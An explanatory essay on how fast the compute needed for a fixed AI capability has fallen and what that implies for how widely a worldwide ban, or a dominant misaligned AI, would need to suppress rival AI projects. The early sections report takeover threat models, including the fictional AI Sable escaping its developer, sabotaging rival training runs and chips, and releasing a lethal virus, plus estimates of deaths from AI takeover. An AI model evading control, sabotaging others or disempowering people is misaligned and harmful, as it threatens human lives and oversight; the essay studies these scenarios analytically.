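# Algorithmic efficiency gains and how far suppression of AI development would have to reach

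## The argument that suppression must reach ever smaller projects

Developers train today's most capable AI systems by having computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust each system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, but researchers keep finding better training methods, designs and data that achieve the same ability with less of it. As AI becomes cheaper to build, the number of groups able to build a given kind can grow from year to year even if nobody makes another chip, which makes it harder to stop people from building a dangerous kind.

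In one scenario, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, has overpowered humanity without mass killing. Armies can no longer act against it, but most people are alive and the farms and power stations still run. The AI wants to prevent anyone from building a second AI that could compete with it, and the question is how many people it has to disable to do so. It might disable only the AI and chip industries by closing the large data centres, seizing or wrecking the factories that make advanced chips, and putting the specialists out of action. Or it might disable the whole population, so that no one anywhere has the means to train an AI, because the computers are gone, because all of them are monitored, or because people are in no condition to use them. The difference matters greatly to the people concerned, since in the first case most of them go on with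 something like their old lives.

Governments enforcing a worldwide ban on dangerous AI would face a similar question, with weaker tools than a dominant AI would have. An agency could inspect a few dozen large data centres, but policing university clusters, small firms and gaming computers would require a much more intrusive state. "Suppressor" here means either the dominant AI or the group of governments.

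### Training compute and the halving time

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train it. An H100, a widely used data-centre chip from Nvidia, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so one running at full speed for a year performs roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the model after training is called *inference*, and it also takes compute. A small project with little hardware can compensate by training for longer, but its hardware still limits how many copies of the finished model it can run and how fast they work.

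An *algorithmic efficiency gain* is the factor by which better algorithms or data cut the training compute needed for the same capability. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP last year and a developer can match it this year with 3 × 10^24, the gain is 3. *Hardware price-performance* is the computing speed that a dollar buys. The two multiply, so if algorithms cut the FLOP threefold in a year and chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing speed per dollar, the same capability costs 4.2 times less. A suppressor can find and close the small number of factories that make advanced chips, but better algorithms are ideas held in papers, code and people's heads.

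A yearly gain converts easily into a *halving time*, the time in which the training compute for a fixed capability falls by half. If the gain is g per year, the requirement after t years is the original one divided by g^t. Setting g^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives ln 2 / ln g years, or in months:

h = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

With g = 3, a round figure near published estimates, h is about 7.6 months. With g = 2 it is 12 months, and even with g = 10 it falls only to 3.6 months.

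The argument rests on these gains compounding over many years. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today (a number chosen for illustration) and that algorithmic efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 3 a year. The compute required would fall by a factor of 243 after five years and about 59,000 after ten, at which point a single H100 could do the training in just under three weeks.

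### The five premises

Laid out in full, the case for saying that suppression has to spread that far needs five premises:

1. The training compute that a given capability requires keeps falling.
2. It falls far enough to bring a dangerous capability within reach of small projects: a university group, a small firm, eventually a person with some good hardware.
3. It would go on falling under suppression, after the large laboratories have closed.
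4. An AI built by a small project would still be dangerous to the suppressor.
5. Nothing short of reaching the owners of the hardware would stop such a project.

If all five hold, the suppressor has to go after smaller and smaller projects, and eventually most people who own a computer.

The suppressor's task depends on which premise fails. If the requirement levels off at a point that only large companies can afford, suppression never has to reach beyond them. If research stops once the laboratories are shut, the requirement stays about where it was at the shutdown, and the suppressor has to reach only those who could meet it then. Controlling something every project needs, such as new chips, might make it unnecessary to visit owners one by one.

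The premise that a small project's AI would be dangerous is the least obvious, because the suppressor also has better algorithms and far more hardware to run them on. The usual answer is that a small AI might copy itself onto other people's machines or design a more capable successor. That answer is weaker if the suppressor has left few chips in the world, all of them under guard, because an AI that escaped would then gain little.

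### Where the argument comes from

Much of this argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. In 2022 he published a list of reasons to expect disaster, now available in a later edition as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. In the fourth item, he argued that humanity cannot simply decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He predicted that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be, and that the capability will then pass to "increasingly weak actors with a smaller and smaller fraction of total computing power". If the powerful actors all held back together,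 he wrote, they would only postpone the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely across the whole Earth.

The first two premises appear there almost word for word. The third appears as a condition. Yudkowsky allowed that halting both kinds of progress would remove the time limit, and he did not claim that this was impossible. He also gave examples of the ever smaller projects. In his example, someone who stops the leader has about six months until Facebook's AI laboratory catches up, and someone who also stops Facebook has perhaps a year until "some eager open-source collaborative" does.

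Yudkowsky's stock example of a sufficient act was using an aligned AI to "burn all GPUs". He called this a mild overestimate of what is needed, though people often cite it as the plan. He added that if it were not an overestimate, burning every GPU would be the correct answer. The strongest form of the fifth premise, which makes every owner of suitable hardware a target, therefore goes slightly further than the text that inspired it.

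A year later, Yudkowsky made this point part of a policy proposal. An open letter had asked for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, and his response in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), called for an indefinite, worldwide stop. It proposed that governments shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the compute anyone may use for training, then move the cap "downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) includes a similar provision, under which an international agency could lower its compute limit as algorithms improve.

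A falling ceiling turns the five premises into a rule, but the TIME article also contains a reason to distrust simple extrapolation from them. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years AI research had taken so far, so the ceiling would have to keep falling for thirty years or more. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 2 × 10^14 in thirty years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start would then need half a millisecond on one H100, which is not believable. The requirement must level off before then, and for a ban that long, the level it reaches matters much more than the present rate of decline.

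### A misaligned AI with the same problem

Both of those texts are about humans trying to stop other humans. The idea that a misaligned AI would have the same worry appears most plainly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. They argue that if humanity has built one superintelligence and is left free with its computers, it could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Even if the two came to terms, the first would have given up half of what it could have had. So the first AI has a motive to "relieve the humans of their more dangerous toys, the nuclear weapons and the computers". This is a motive for disarming people, but they argue that humanity would die anyway, for instance because the AI's factories would heat the planet beyond what people can survive.

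The book also tells a fictional story in which an AI named Sable escapes from its developer and spends months in roughly the position of the suppressor described above. Sable worries mainly about rival AIs, so it secretly spoils other companies' training runs, slips errors into the next generation of chips and stirs up quarrels among leading researchers. This slows the industry but doesn't stop it. Sable cannot get into laboratories whose data centres have no connection to the internet, and it fears that a military project will produce an AI that equals it or could destroy it. It also cannot kill everyone yet, because it needs people to mine metals and make chips and robots. It eventually releases a virus that causes cancers, the cure for which depends on AI models and the world's GPUs, and half a year later a tenth of humanity is dead.

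Sable's narrow campaign fails because it cannot reach a few well-funded laboratories. Hobbyists with efficient algorithms play no part in the plot. The story does give a reason for the premise about danger, since Sable thinks that even an AI dumber than itself could destroy it, if that AI were clever enough to build something smarter and foolish enough to try.

In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares explained why an AI might not settle for disarmament. He wrote in a footnote that taking humans apart for materials sounds much easier than building a monitoring system pervasive enough to catch every attempt at a rival superintelligence while clever people work to subvert it. He assumed that the AI would have to monitor everyone.

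Critics argue that suppression on this scale would take few resources and would not require killing people. In a comment on the same post, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at more like 50% than 99%. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter argued that several superintelligent AI police officers for every living human would take few resources compared with the energy needed to keep the humans alive. On this view, an AI could reach every computer owner on Earth without killing any of them, which makes suppression across the whole population far less outlandish than it first sounds.

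In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He thought that killing most people could help an AI hold on to power while humans were still a slight threat to it, but that sparing them could also help by keeping human allies for a transitional period. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He counted people as dead if they were changed without their consent so thoroughly that they became extremely different, so an AI that disabled the population by rewiring its minds would count as having killed it.

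Not everyone thinks that the in-between outcome is stable. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expected either relatively few deaths or extinction, because humans would fight back. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that survival is possible but consider it overwhelmingly unlikely.

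Soares and his critics disagree partly about timing. An AI that already commands the industry of an advanced civilisation could easily supply AI police for every human. An AI that has only just won, and still depends on human miners and chip factories, has no such police and has to choose its targets, so the number of possible rival projects matters most in this early period. In the book's story, three years pass between Sable's escape and the breakthrough that makes it superintelligent. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 27-fold in that time. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, that would let in many organisations that could not have built a rival at the outset, but still exclude nearly everyone whose only computer is a laptop.

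## How fast the compute for a fixed capability has fallen

The first of the five premises is that the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and researchers have measured this premise more than the others. Nearly every published estimate shows a fall, but the estimated rates range from less than 2× a year to nearly 60×.

Any estimate requires each model's capability, training compute and release date. Anson Ho, who studies these trends at the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes the disagreement between estimates mostly to a shortage of good data. Companies often keep their training compute secret. Benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, become too easy within a year or two, so few of them can compare models released far apart.

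Researchers then estimate the rate either by fixing a capability level and fitting a trend to the least compute used to reach it over the years, or by using all the models at once to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and date.

### A line through the cheapest models

To draw the trend line, a researcher picks a capability level, finds the first model that reached it, and then keeps each later model that did so with less training compute than any earlier one. The researcher plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. If the compute required falls by a constant factor each year, the points form a straight line. A tenfold yearly fall lowers that line by one power of ten a year.

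In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured the training compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, on a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, a network could do this with 44 times less compute, a halving every 16 months, or an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. According to *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the work, Moore's Law (the long-running trend towards cheaper computing) would have cut the cost only 11-fold over the same years.

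The 44× gain came partly from fewer passes through the training images and partly from less arithmetic per pass. The first part depends on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a gain of 30×. Any waste in the starting model therefore raises the measured gain.

The choice of capability level matters even more. An old design might need a practically unlimited amount of compute to match a recent model, so algorithms appear responsible for nearly all the improvement at a demanding level but only a modest share at an easy one. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, switching from an easy level to a difficult one can change the estimated pace of progress by around a factor of ten.

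### An equation for all the models

Fitting an equation avoids having to choose a performance level, because the fit in effect averages over all of them. But Ho noted in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that the fit needs a lot of good data and requires assuming a particular formula for how performance improves with scale, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

The best-known example is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the finding that a language model's error in predicting text, its *loss*, falls in a regular way as the model and its training data grow. Their equation was:

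L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and E the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. A, B, α and β are constants. The two q terms stand for algorithmic efficiency, so if q_D doubles, a developer gets the same benefit from half the data. Ho and his co-authors assumed that both q terms grow exponentially over time, then fitted the constants and growth rates to the losses of real models.

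"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate was based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gave a much wider range of 1.5 to 64 on updated data, but the central estimate was still roughly 3.

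This estimate covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Epoch AI also notes in its summary of the study that algorithms improved while developers were scaling up compute, so it is hard to tell which of the two made models better.

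Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a specific objection based on that difficulty. In the equation above, efficiency depends only on the year, so every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time. This is false, but it would do little harm if the differences between laboratories were unrelated to how much compute and data they use. However, a laboratory decides how much to scale up after seeing how good its algorithms are.

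Whitfill showed what happens by looking at the data term alone and taking logarithms:

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × (years elapsed)

β measures how much the loss falls when data grows, and β_year how much it falls each year with data held fixed. Dividing β_year by β gives the yearly progress in efficiency. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit credits data with some of what the algorithms did. β then comes out too high and progress too slow. If better algorithms let a laboratory win with less data, the error goes the other way and progress looks too fast.

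There is some evidence that the second error is larger. β is around 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, but was around 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The growth rate of efficiency is calculated by dividing by β, so it might be overstated about ninefold. Because that rate is an exponent, correcting it would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 72 and cut the yearly gain from 2.8× to about 1.12×.

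That would nearly eliminate the problem of small projects, but Whitfill called it very much a first-pass argument, since the experiments and the fit could differ for many other reasons. Ho and his co-authors had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% when the hidden quality of a laboratory's algorithms had a correlation of 0.5 with its dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warned against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed laboratories to differ.

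Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but he also offered a comparison that does not depend on the disputed equation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same training compute as its GPT-3 of 2020 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From how MMLU scores rise with compute, he estimated an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. One pair of models proves little, but this result would be surprising if the true figure were 1.12×.

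### One scale for many benchmarks

The 2024 study needed tests old enough to cover eleven years, so it could only measure how well models predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this limit by combining 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as C increases relative to D, reaching 50% when the two are equal. Enough models had taken several of the same tests for the fit to place all 179 on the scale, including pairs with no test in common. The estimated C was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

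They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

k is the capability gained by scaling up, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate the two, they looked at models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Within such a family b stays the same, so the slope of capability against compute gives k. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With that value they could calculate b for every other model, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about 6×.

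The estimate of k comes from only twelve models, and because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it can change the result a lot. Ho and colleagues found a k of 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. If b's yearly rise stays at 0.297, those values give gains of 4.4× and 12× a year. Their full estimates for the two families were 4× and 20×, and the confidence intervals across the three families ran from 1× to 50× (Ho's essay later put the bottom at 2×). They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it.

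They also estimated the same rate in other ways. Estimating k from all models at once, whatever the recipe, gave only 2.7× to 3.5× a year. They expected this method to underestimate the rate because newer models tend to be both larger and better made, so the fit attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better recipes. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gave 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×.

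Finally, they sorted models into narrow bands of capability and fitted a trend line wherever at least three models in a band had each set a new low for training compute. The estimated gains ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They considered this method quite unreliable, citing GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a month's progress gives a gain of 5^12 a year, or about 240 million×.

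### Scher's lines and Shah's objections

Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, thought the direct method deserved more weight. In December 2025 he applied it to language models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, keeping only estimates that Epoch marks as confident or likely. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time, and he drew a separate line for every fifth point on it.

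His lines had a median fall of 16× a year, a halving time of about three months. Their average, using weights he chose, was 57× a year, a halving time of about two months. After comparing these figures with earlier work, he estimated a fall of 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

As a check, he compared two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By his calculation, Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23, one-eleventh as much, and beat the older model on the benchmarks. On the 57× trend, a fall of that size would take 7.1 months.

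The Qwen comparison also shows a weakness of counting only training compute. The newer model is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. It produced around 60 million *tokens* (the word fragments in which a model writes) to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimated that running the tests cost about $38 for the new model and $3.40 for the old. The new model therefore took one-eleventh as much compute to train but cost eleven times as much to use. This trade doesn't account for all of the gain, since the two models were very close in ability without their post-training.

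Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark study, raised several objections. The first was that two models drove the results, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. He thought both had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When Scher removed them, the weighted average was 44× and the median was still 16×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about this.

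Shah still thought the method was too erratic to trust. One of Scher's trend lines showed the compute for a fixed capability falling by 30,000× a year. Another fell by 1.15× a year when only the most confident compute estimates were used, and some fell by billions when doubtful estimates were included. Each line runs through at most eight models. One began with Grok 3, and a competitor that used much less compute reached the same level about a week later, though nobody thinks the field improved that much in a week. Scher replied that he put little faith in any exact number, but that even the lower results were generally higher than the 3× a year he had previously believed. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for the fall in compute needed to reproduce an existing capability.

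Shah also suspected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time, so that a newer model can match an older one's score without matching its general ability. Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with ones that they do not. Models scored 0.12 units of capability higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the leading models' pace, and the difference was not statistically significant. Such training is therefore unlikely to explain most of the measured gain, though a company can train for a benchmark that it never reports.

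The two men also disagreed about how much the cost of running a model matters. Scher thought it mattered little for catastrophic risk, because it is small next to what many dangerous groups can spend. He cited a study in which language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 each. Shah answered that today's models are far from being catastrophically dangerous, and that running costs are large enough to matter on the hardest tasks the models can usefully do. Shah's point seems more important for someone trying to suppress rival AIs. Unlike a single attack, competing with a dominant AI would take a long time and probably many copies of the model, so a model that takes little compute to train but a lot to run may still need some of the hardware that the efficient training saved.

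DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher and Shah each ended by forecasting the lowest training compute of any model to reach 65 a year later. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 12.7-fold reduction, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Their forecasts were closer than their argument suggested, although Shah added that the index would probably overstate the progress he cared about.

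The date they chose passed on 29 September 2026, and nobody appears to have published a verdict yet. A verdict requires a compute estimate for every plausible candidate and scores on the index as it stood in 2025, which Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change. Shah's interval is the more informative test. If every qualifying model used more than 10^24 FLOP, the compute needed fell less than fourfold, and both men's central estimates of the rate were too high.

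### Progress that every developer shares

A line through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute tracks the best recipe at each date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of the improvement reaches all developers. They collected the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then split each model's score into the effects of its training compute, release period and developer, plus a residual. The release-period effect, converted into compute, measures the progress that developers share.

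That shared progress amounted to 7.5× between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 or 20 months apart, so the yearly rate is roughly 3.5×, close to the older figure for pre-training.

Their detailed results make even this look uncertain. The estimated effect was almost the same for the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024) as for the last, so nearly all the gain came between the first two periods. When they kept only the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain over the whole time shrank to about 2.2×, which they could not distinguish statistically from no gain. They also left out reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering, and so missed the main improvement of the last few months they covered.

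Individual companies and models differed much more. Microsoft needed about 60 times less compute than small developers to get the same performance, and DeepSeek needed 2.3 times less. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. The least compute that any major developer needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 FLOP to 10^21.4. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. The first of these models appeared no earlier than the start of 2023, so the compute needed fell at least 6-fold a year among major developers and at least 60-fold a year with small developers included.

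This helps explain why the lines are so steep. With such wide variation, the lowest compute figure among many models is likely to be lower than the lowest among a few, even if the typical developer has learned nothing. Underestimating a model's compute has the same effect. The steep lines still matter to a suppressor, because one very efficient recipe is enough if other people can copy it. If the recipe stays inside one company, a small project elsewhere can only count on something closer to the shared rate.

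### The estimates side by side

There is still no good measurement of post-training. Scher counted only pre-training compute for most models because he judged that post-training adds less than a tenth to it, though he noted that Grok 4 used much more. When developers spend heavily on post-training, leaving it out understates the compute the new model used and so overstates the fall. The 2024 study leaves out the benefits of post-training, which biases its estimate the other way. Ho's essay cites a rough estimate that a single post-training technique is usually worth as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute, and another that early reasoning models gained about 10× on some science and mathematics tests.

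Ho's own guess, counting all training compute, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He added that he might give a different number on another day. The table compares his guess with the other estimates and with the loose statement that the requirement "halves every year or so". The last column shows how long the requirement would take to fall a thousandfold if each rate held.

| Estimate | Factor per year | Range given | Halving time | Time for a thousandfold fall |
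|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's first-pass correction to the 2024 study | 1.1× | none | 72 months | 60 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none | 16 months | 13 years |
| "Halves every year or so" | 2× | none | 12 months | 10 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, pre-training | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× (revised) | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | about 3.5× | none | 7 months | 5.6 years |
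| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.6 months | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, cheapest models | 10× | 2× to 400× | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| Ho's guess in his 2026 essay | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| Scher, median of his lines | 16× | 2× to 30,000× | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Scher's own estimate | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.8 months | 2.3 years |
| Scher, weighted average of his lines | 57× | none | 2.1 months | 1.7 years |

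For language models, halving every year matches the bottom of both Ho's and Scher's 80% intervals, so it is a reasonable cautious assumption but too slow for a central estimate. Suppose a government sets a ban's compute ceiling at exactly what a dangerous capability needs today and halves it every year. If the requirement falls 10× a year instead, then after three years the ceiling allows 125 times the compute the capability needs.

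The evidence best supports a 3× to 10× annual fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. The lower figure covers pre-training and what developers share, and the higher one also includes post-training and the better recipes. Scher's larger numbers may be right for some capabilities over a year or two, but each depends on very few models.

None of these studies shows that such rates can last. Ho pointed out that a gain of 10× a year over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be a millionfold. The two models' designs do not look different enough to account for that. He thought much of the gain had come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Some of it may also exist only for large training runs, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). If so, a small project could not count on the same rate.

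## Why small projects may gain less than large ones

Some efficiency improvements help every training run equally, but others help a large run far more than a small one. Gundlach and colleagues, a group at MIT, attribute most of the progress in training language models to the second kind. A single figure such as "threefold a year" does not capture this difference.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

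Suppose an old training method reaches some result with C FLOP, and a new method reaches the same result with only C / f(C) FLOP. The gain, f(C), may depend on C. If f(C) is 2 for every C, the new method halves the compute for every project. If f grows with C, the improvement is a *scale-dependent gain*, which might reduce compute very little on a gaming computer but by a factor of 100 in a large data centre.

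As an invented example, an algorithmic improvement might reduce the compute a run needs by a factor of f(C) = (C / 10^15)^0.2, where C is the FLOP the run needed before the improvement. A run of 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could finish in a little over a day, would gain a factor of 10, while a run of 10^25 FLOP would gain a factor of 100. If some capability first appeared in a 10^25 FLOP run and researchers then made three such improvements in succession, each with the same f relative to the method before it, the first would reduce the requirement to 10^23 FLOP. The second would reduce it by a factor of only about 40, and the third by less still, because it would apply to an even smaller run.

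| Improvement | FLOP required before | Gain | FLOP required after | If every gain were 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10^25 | 100× | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Second | 10^23 | 40× | 2.5 × 10^21 | 10^21 |
| Third | 2.5 × 10^21 | 19× | 1.3 × 10^20 | 10^19 |

The total gain is about 76,000× instead of a million. Extrapolating from the first gain at a constant rate would predict that small projects reach the capability sooner than they would, and the error would grow with every step. In this example the requirement cannot fall below 10^15 FLOP, because f equals 1 there.

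### What the MIT experiments found

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and his colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 2024 estimate of an 8-month halving time. Between 2012 and 2023, that rate compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000×.

Most of their work compares two network designs. The *Transformer*, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, relates each word directly to the words before it. The *LSTM*, the previous leading design, processes words one at a time and keeps a running memory.

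Researchers started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. With the older method of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range, it needed 1.87 times as much compute. With the older optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, it needed 1.67 times as much, and with an older way of representing word order, 1.44 times as much. Changes to the schedule for the size of each adjustment made less than 5% difference.

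Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives 21.7×. When Gundlach and his colleagues compared the complete modern Transformer with the LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9×. They suggest that the parts of a design suit each other, so an old part does more damage in a modern network than it did in its original one. Multiplying the savings claimed for many published techniques will therefore overstate the total.

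They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer, and fitted this curve to the results:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is again the loss, 1.9 is the part that scaling cannot remove, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. The fitted α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives a saving f(C) that grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute goes up tenfold. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one.

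A Transformer with 2017-style parts had an α of 0.089, very close to that of the modern version, so the later refinements seem to help by about the same modest factor at every size.

The other scale-dependent change in their account concerns how to divide compute between a bigger network and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any increase in compute into the network. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model named Chinchilla that the two should grow roughly together. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, this switch saves about 1.2× on a run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.4× at 10^22 and 18× at 10^24. Small projects gained almost nothing from it because the old advice had wasted very little of their compute.

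To estimate the gains over the whole period, Gundlach and his colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move to Transformers gave a 352× gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, and everything else they counted 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Because the gains multiply, they compared shares on a logarithmic scale, where the scale-dependent Transformer and Chinchilla gains make up 88% of the total. The total still falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, which they thought might come from better data, errors in the slopes, or many small inventions they had not counted.

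At around 10^15 FLOP, the total gain is far smaller. The study's estimate is about 76×, which is the measured 7.9× multiplied by published estimates for three things it did not test: better datasets (3×), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×), and *mixture-of-experts* networks, which use only some of their parts for each token (2×). Even 100× over the eleven years would be only 1.5× a year. At 10^16 FLOP, by the study's calculation, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32× that Moore's Law would deliver in a decade. Small projects in that period may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

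Neil Thompson, who worked on both studies, had emphasized wider access when describing the 2024 one. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, he said that each year, levels of performance once out of reach "become accessible to more users". The two positions are compatible because the compute needed for an existing capability can keep falling, which gives more people access to it, while each new idea helps the biggest developers most.

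Scale-dependence also makes the yearly rate depend on which algorithm is the baseline. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) supposes that the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times at the scale of 2025, with no algorithmic improvements in between. The method of the 2024 study would still show a tenfold gain. Gundlach and his colleagues show the same effect with mixture-of-experts Transformers that grow each year. These seem to improve by 63% a year against the LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×, so the yearly improvement is zero. Small projects already use Transformers, so they cannot gain again from switching away from the LSTM.

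### How much the extrapolation can bear

The weakest step is extrapolating from tiny experiments to real models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho pointed out that the experiments used 10^18 FLOP or less, so the large-scale figures extend the curves by around five powers of ten. The slopes might change over that range. Ho understood that the team had little compute, and the final experiments in the current version took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

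The total gain depends heavily on the slopes. The team's own checks found that it could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860× if the gap between the two values of α is 25% larger or smaller, with the measured result at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. The abstract for the 2026 conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The share from scale-dependent changes has been much steadier, at close to 90% in both versions. Because the field moved on, the best settings for a large LSTM may never have been found, and a better-tuned LSTM would narrow the gap.

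The paper may understate its case by treating the gain from mixture-of-experts networks as a constant 2×. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites two later studies in which this gain rises with scale, though they disagree about its size. One estimates 7× for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates 20× for a run of only 10^20 FLOP.

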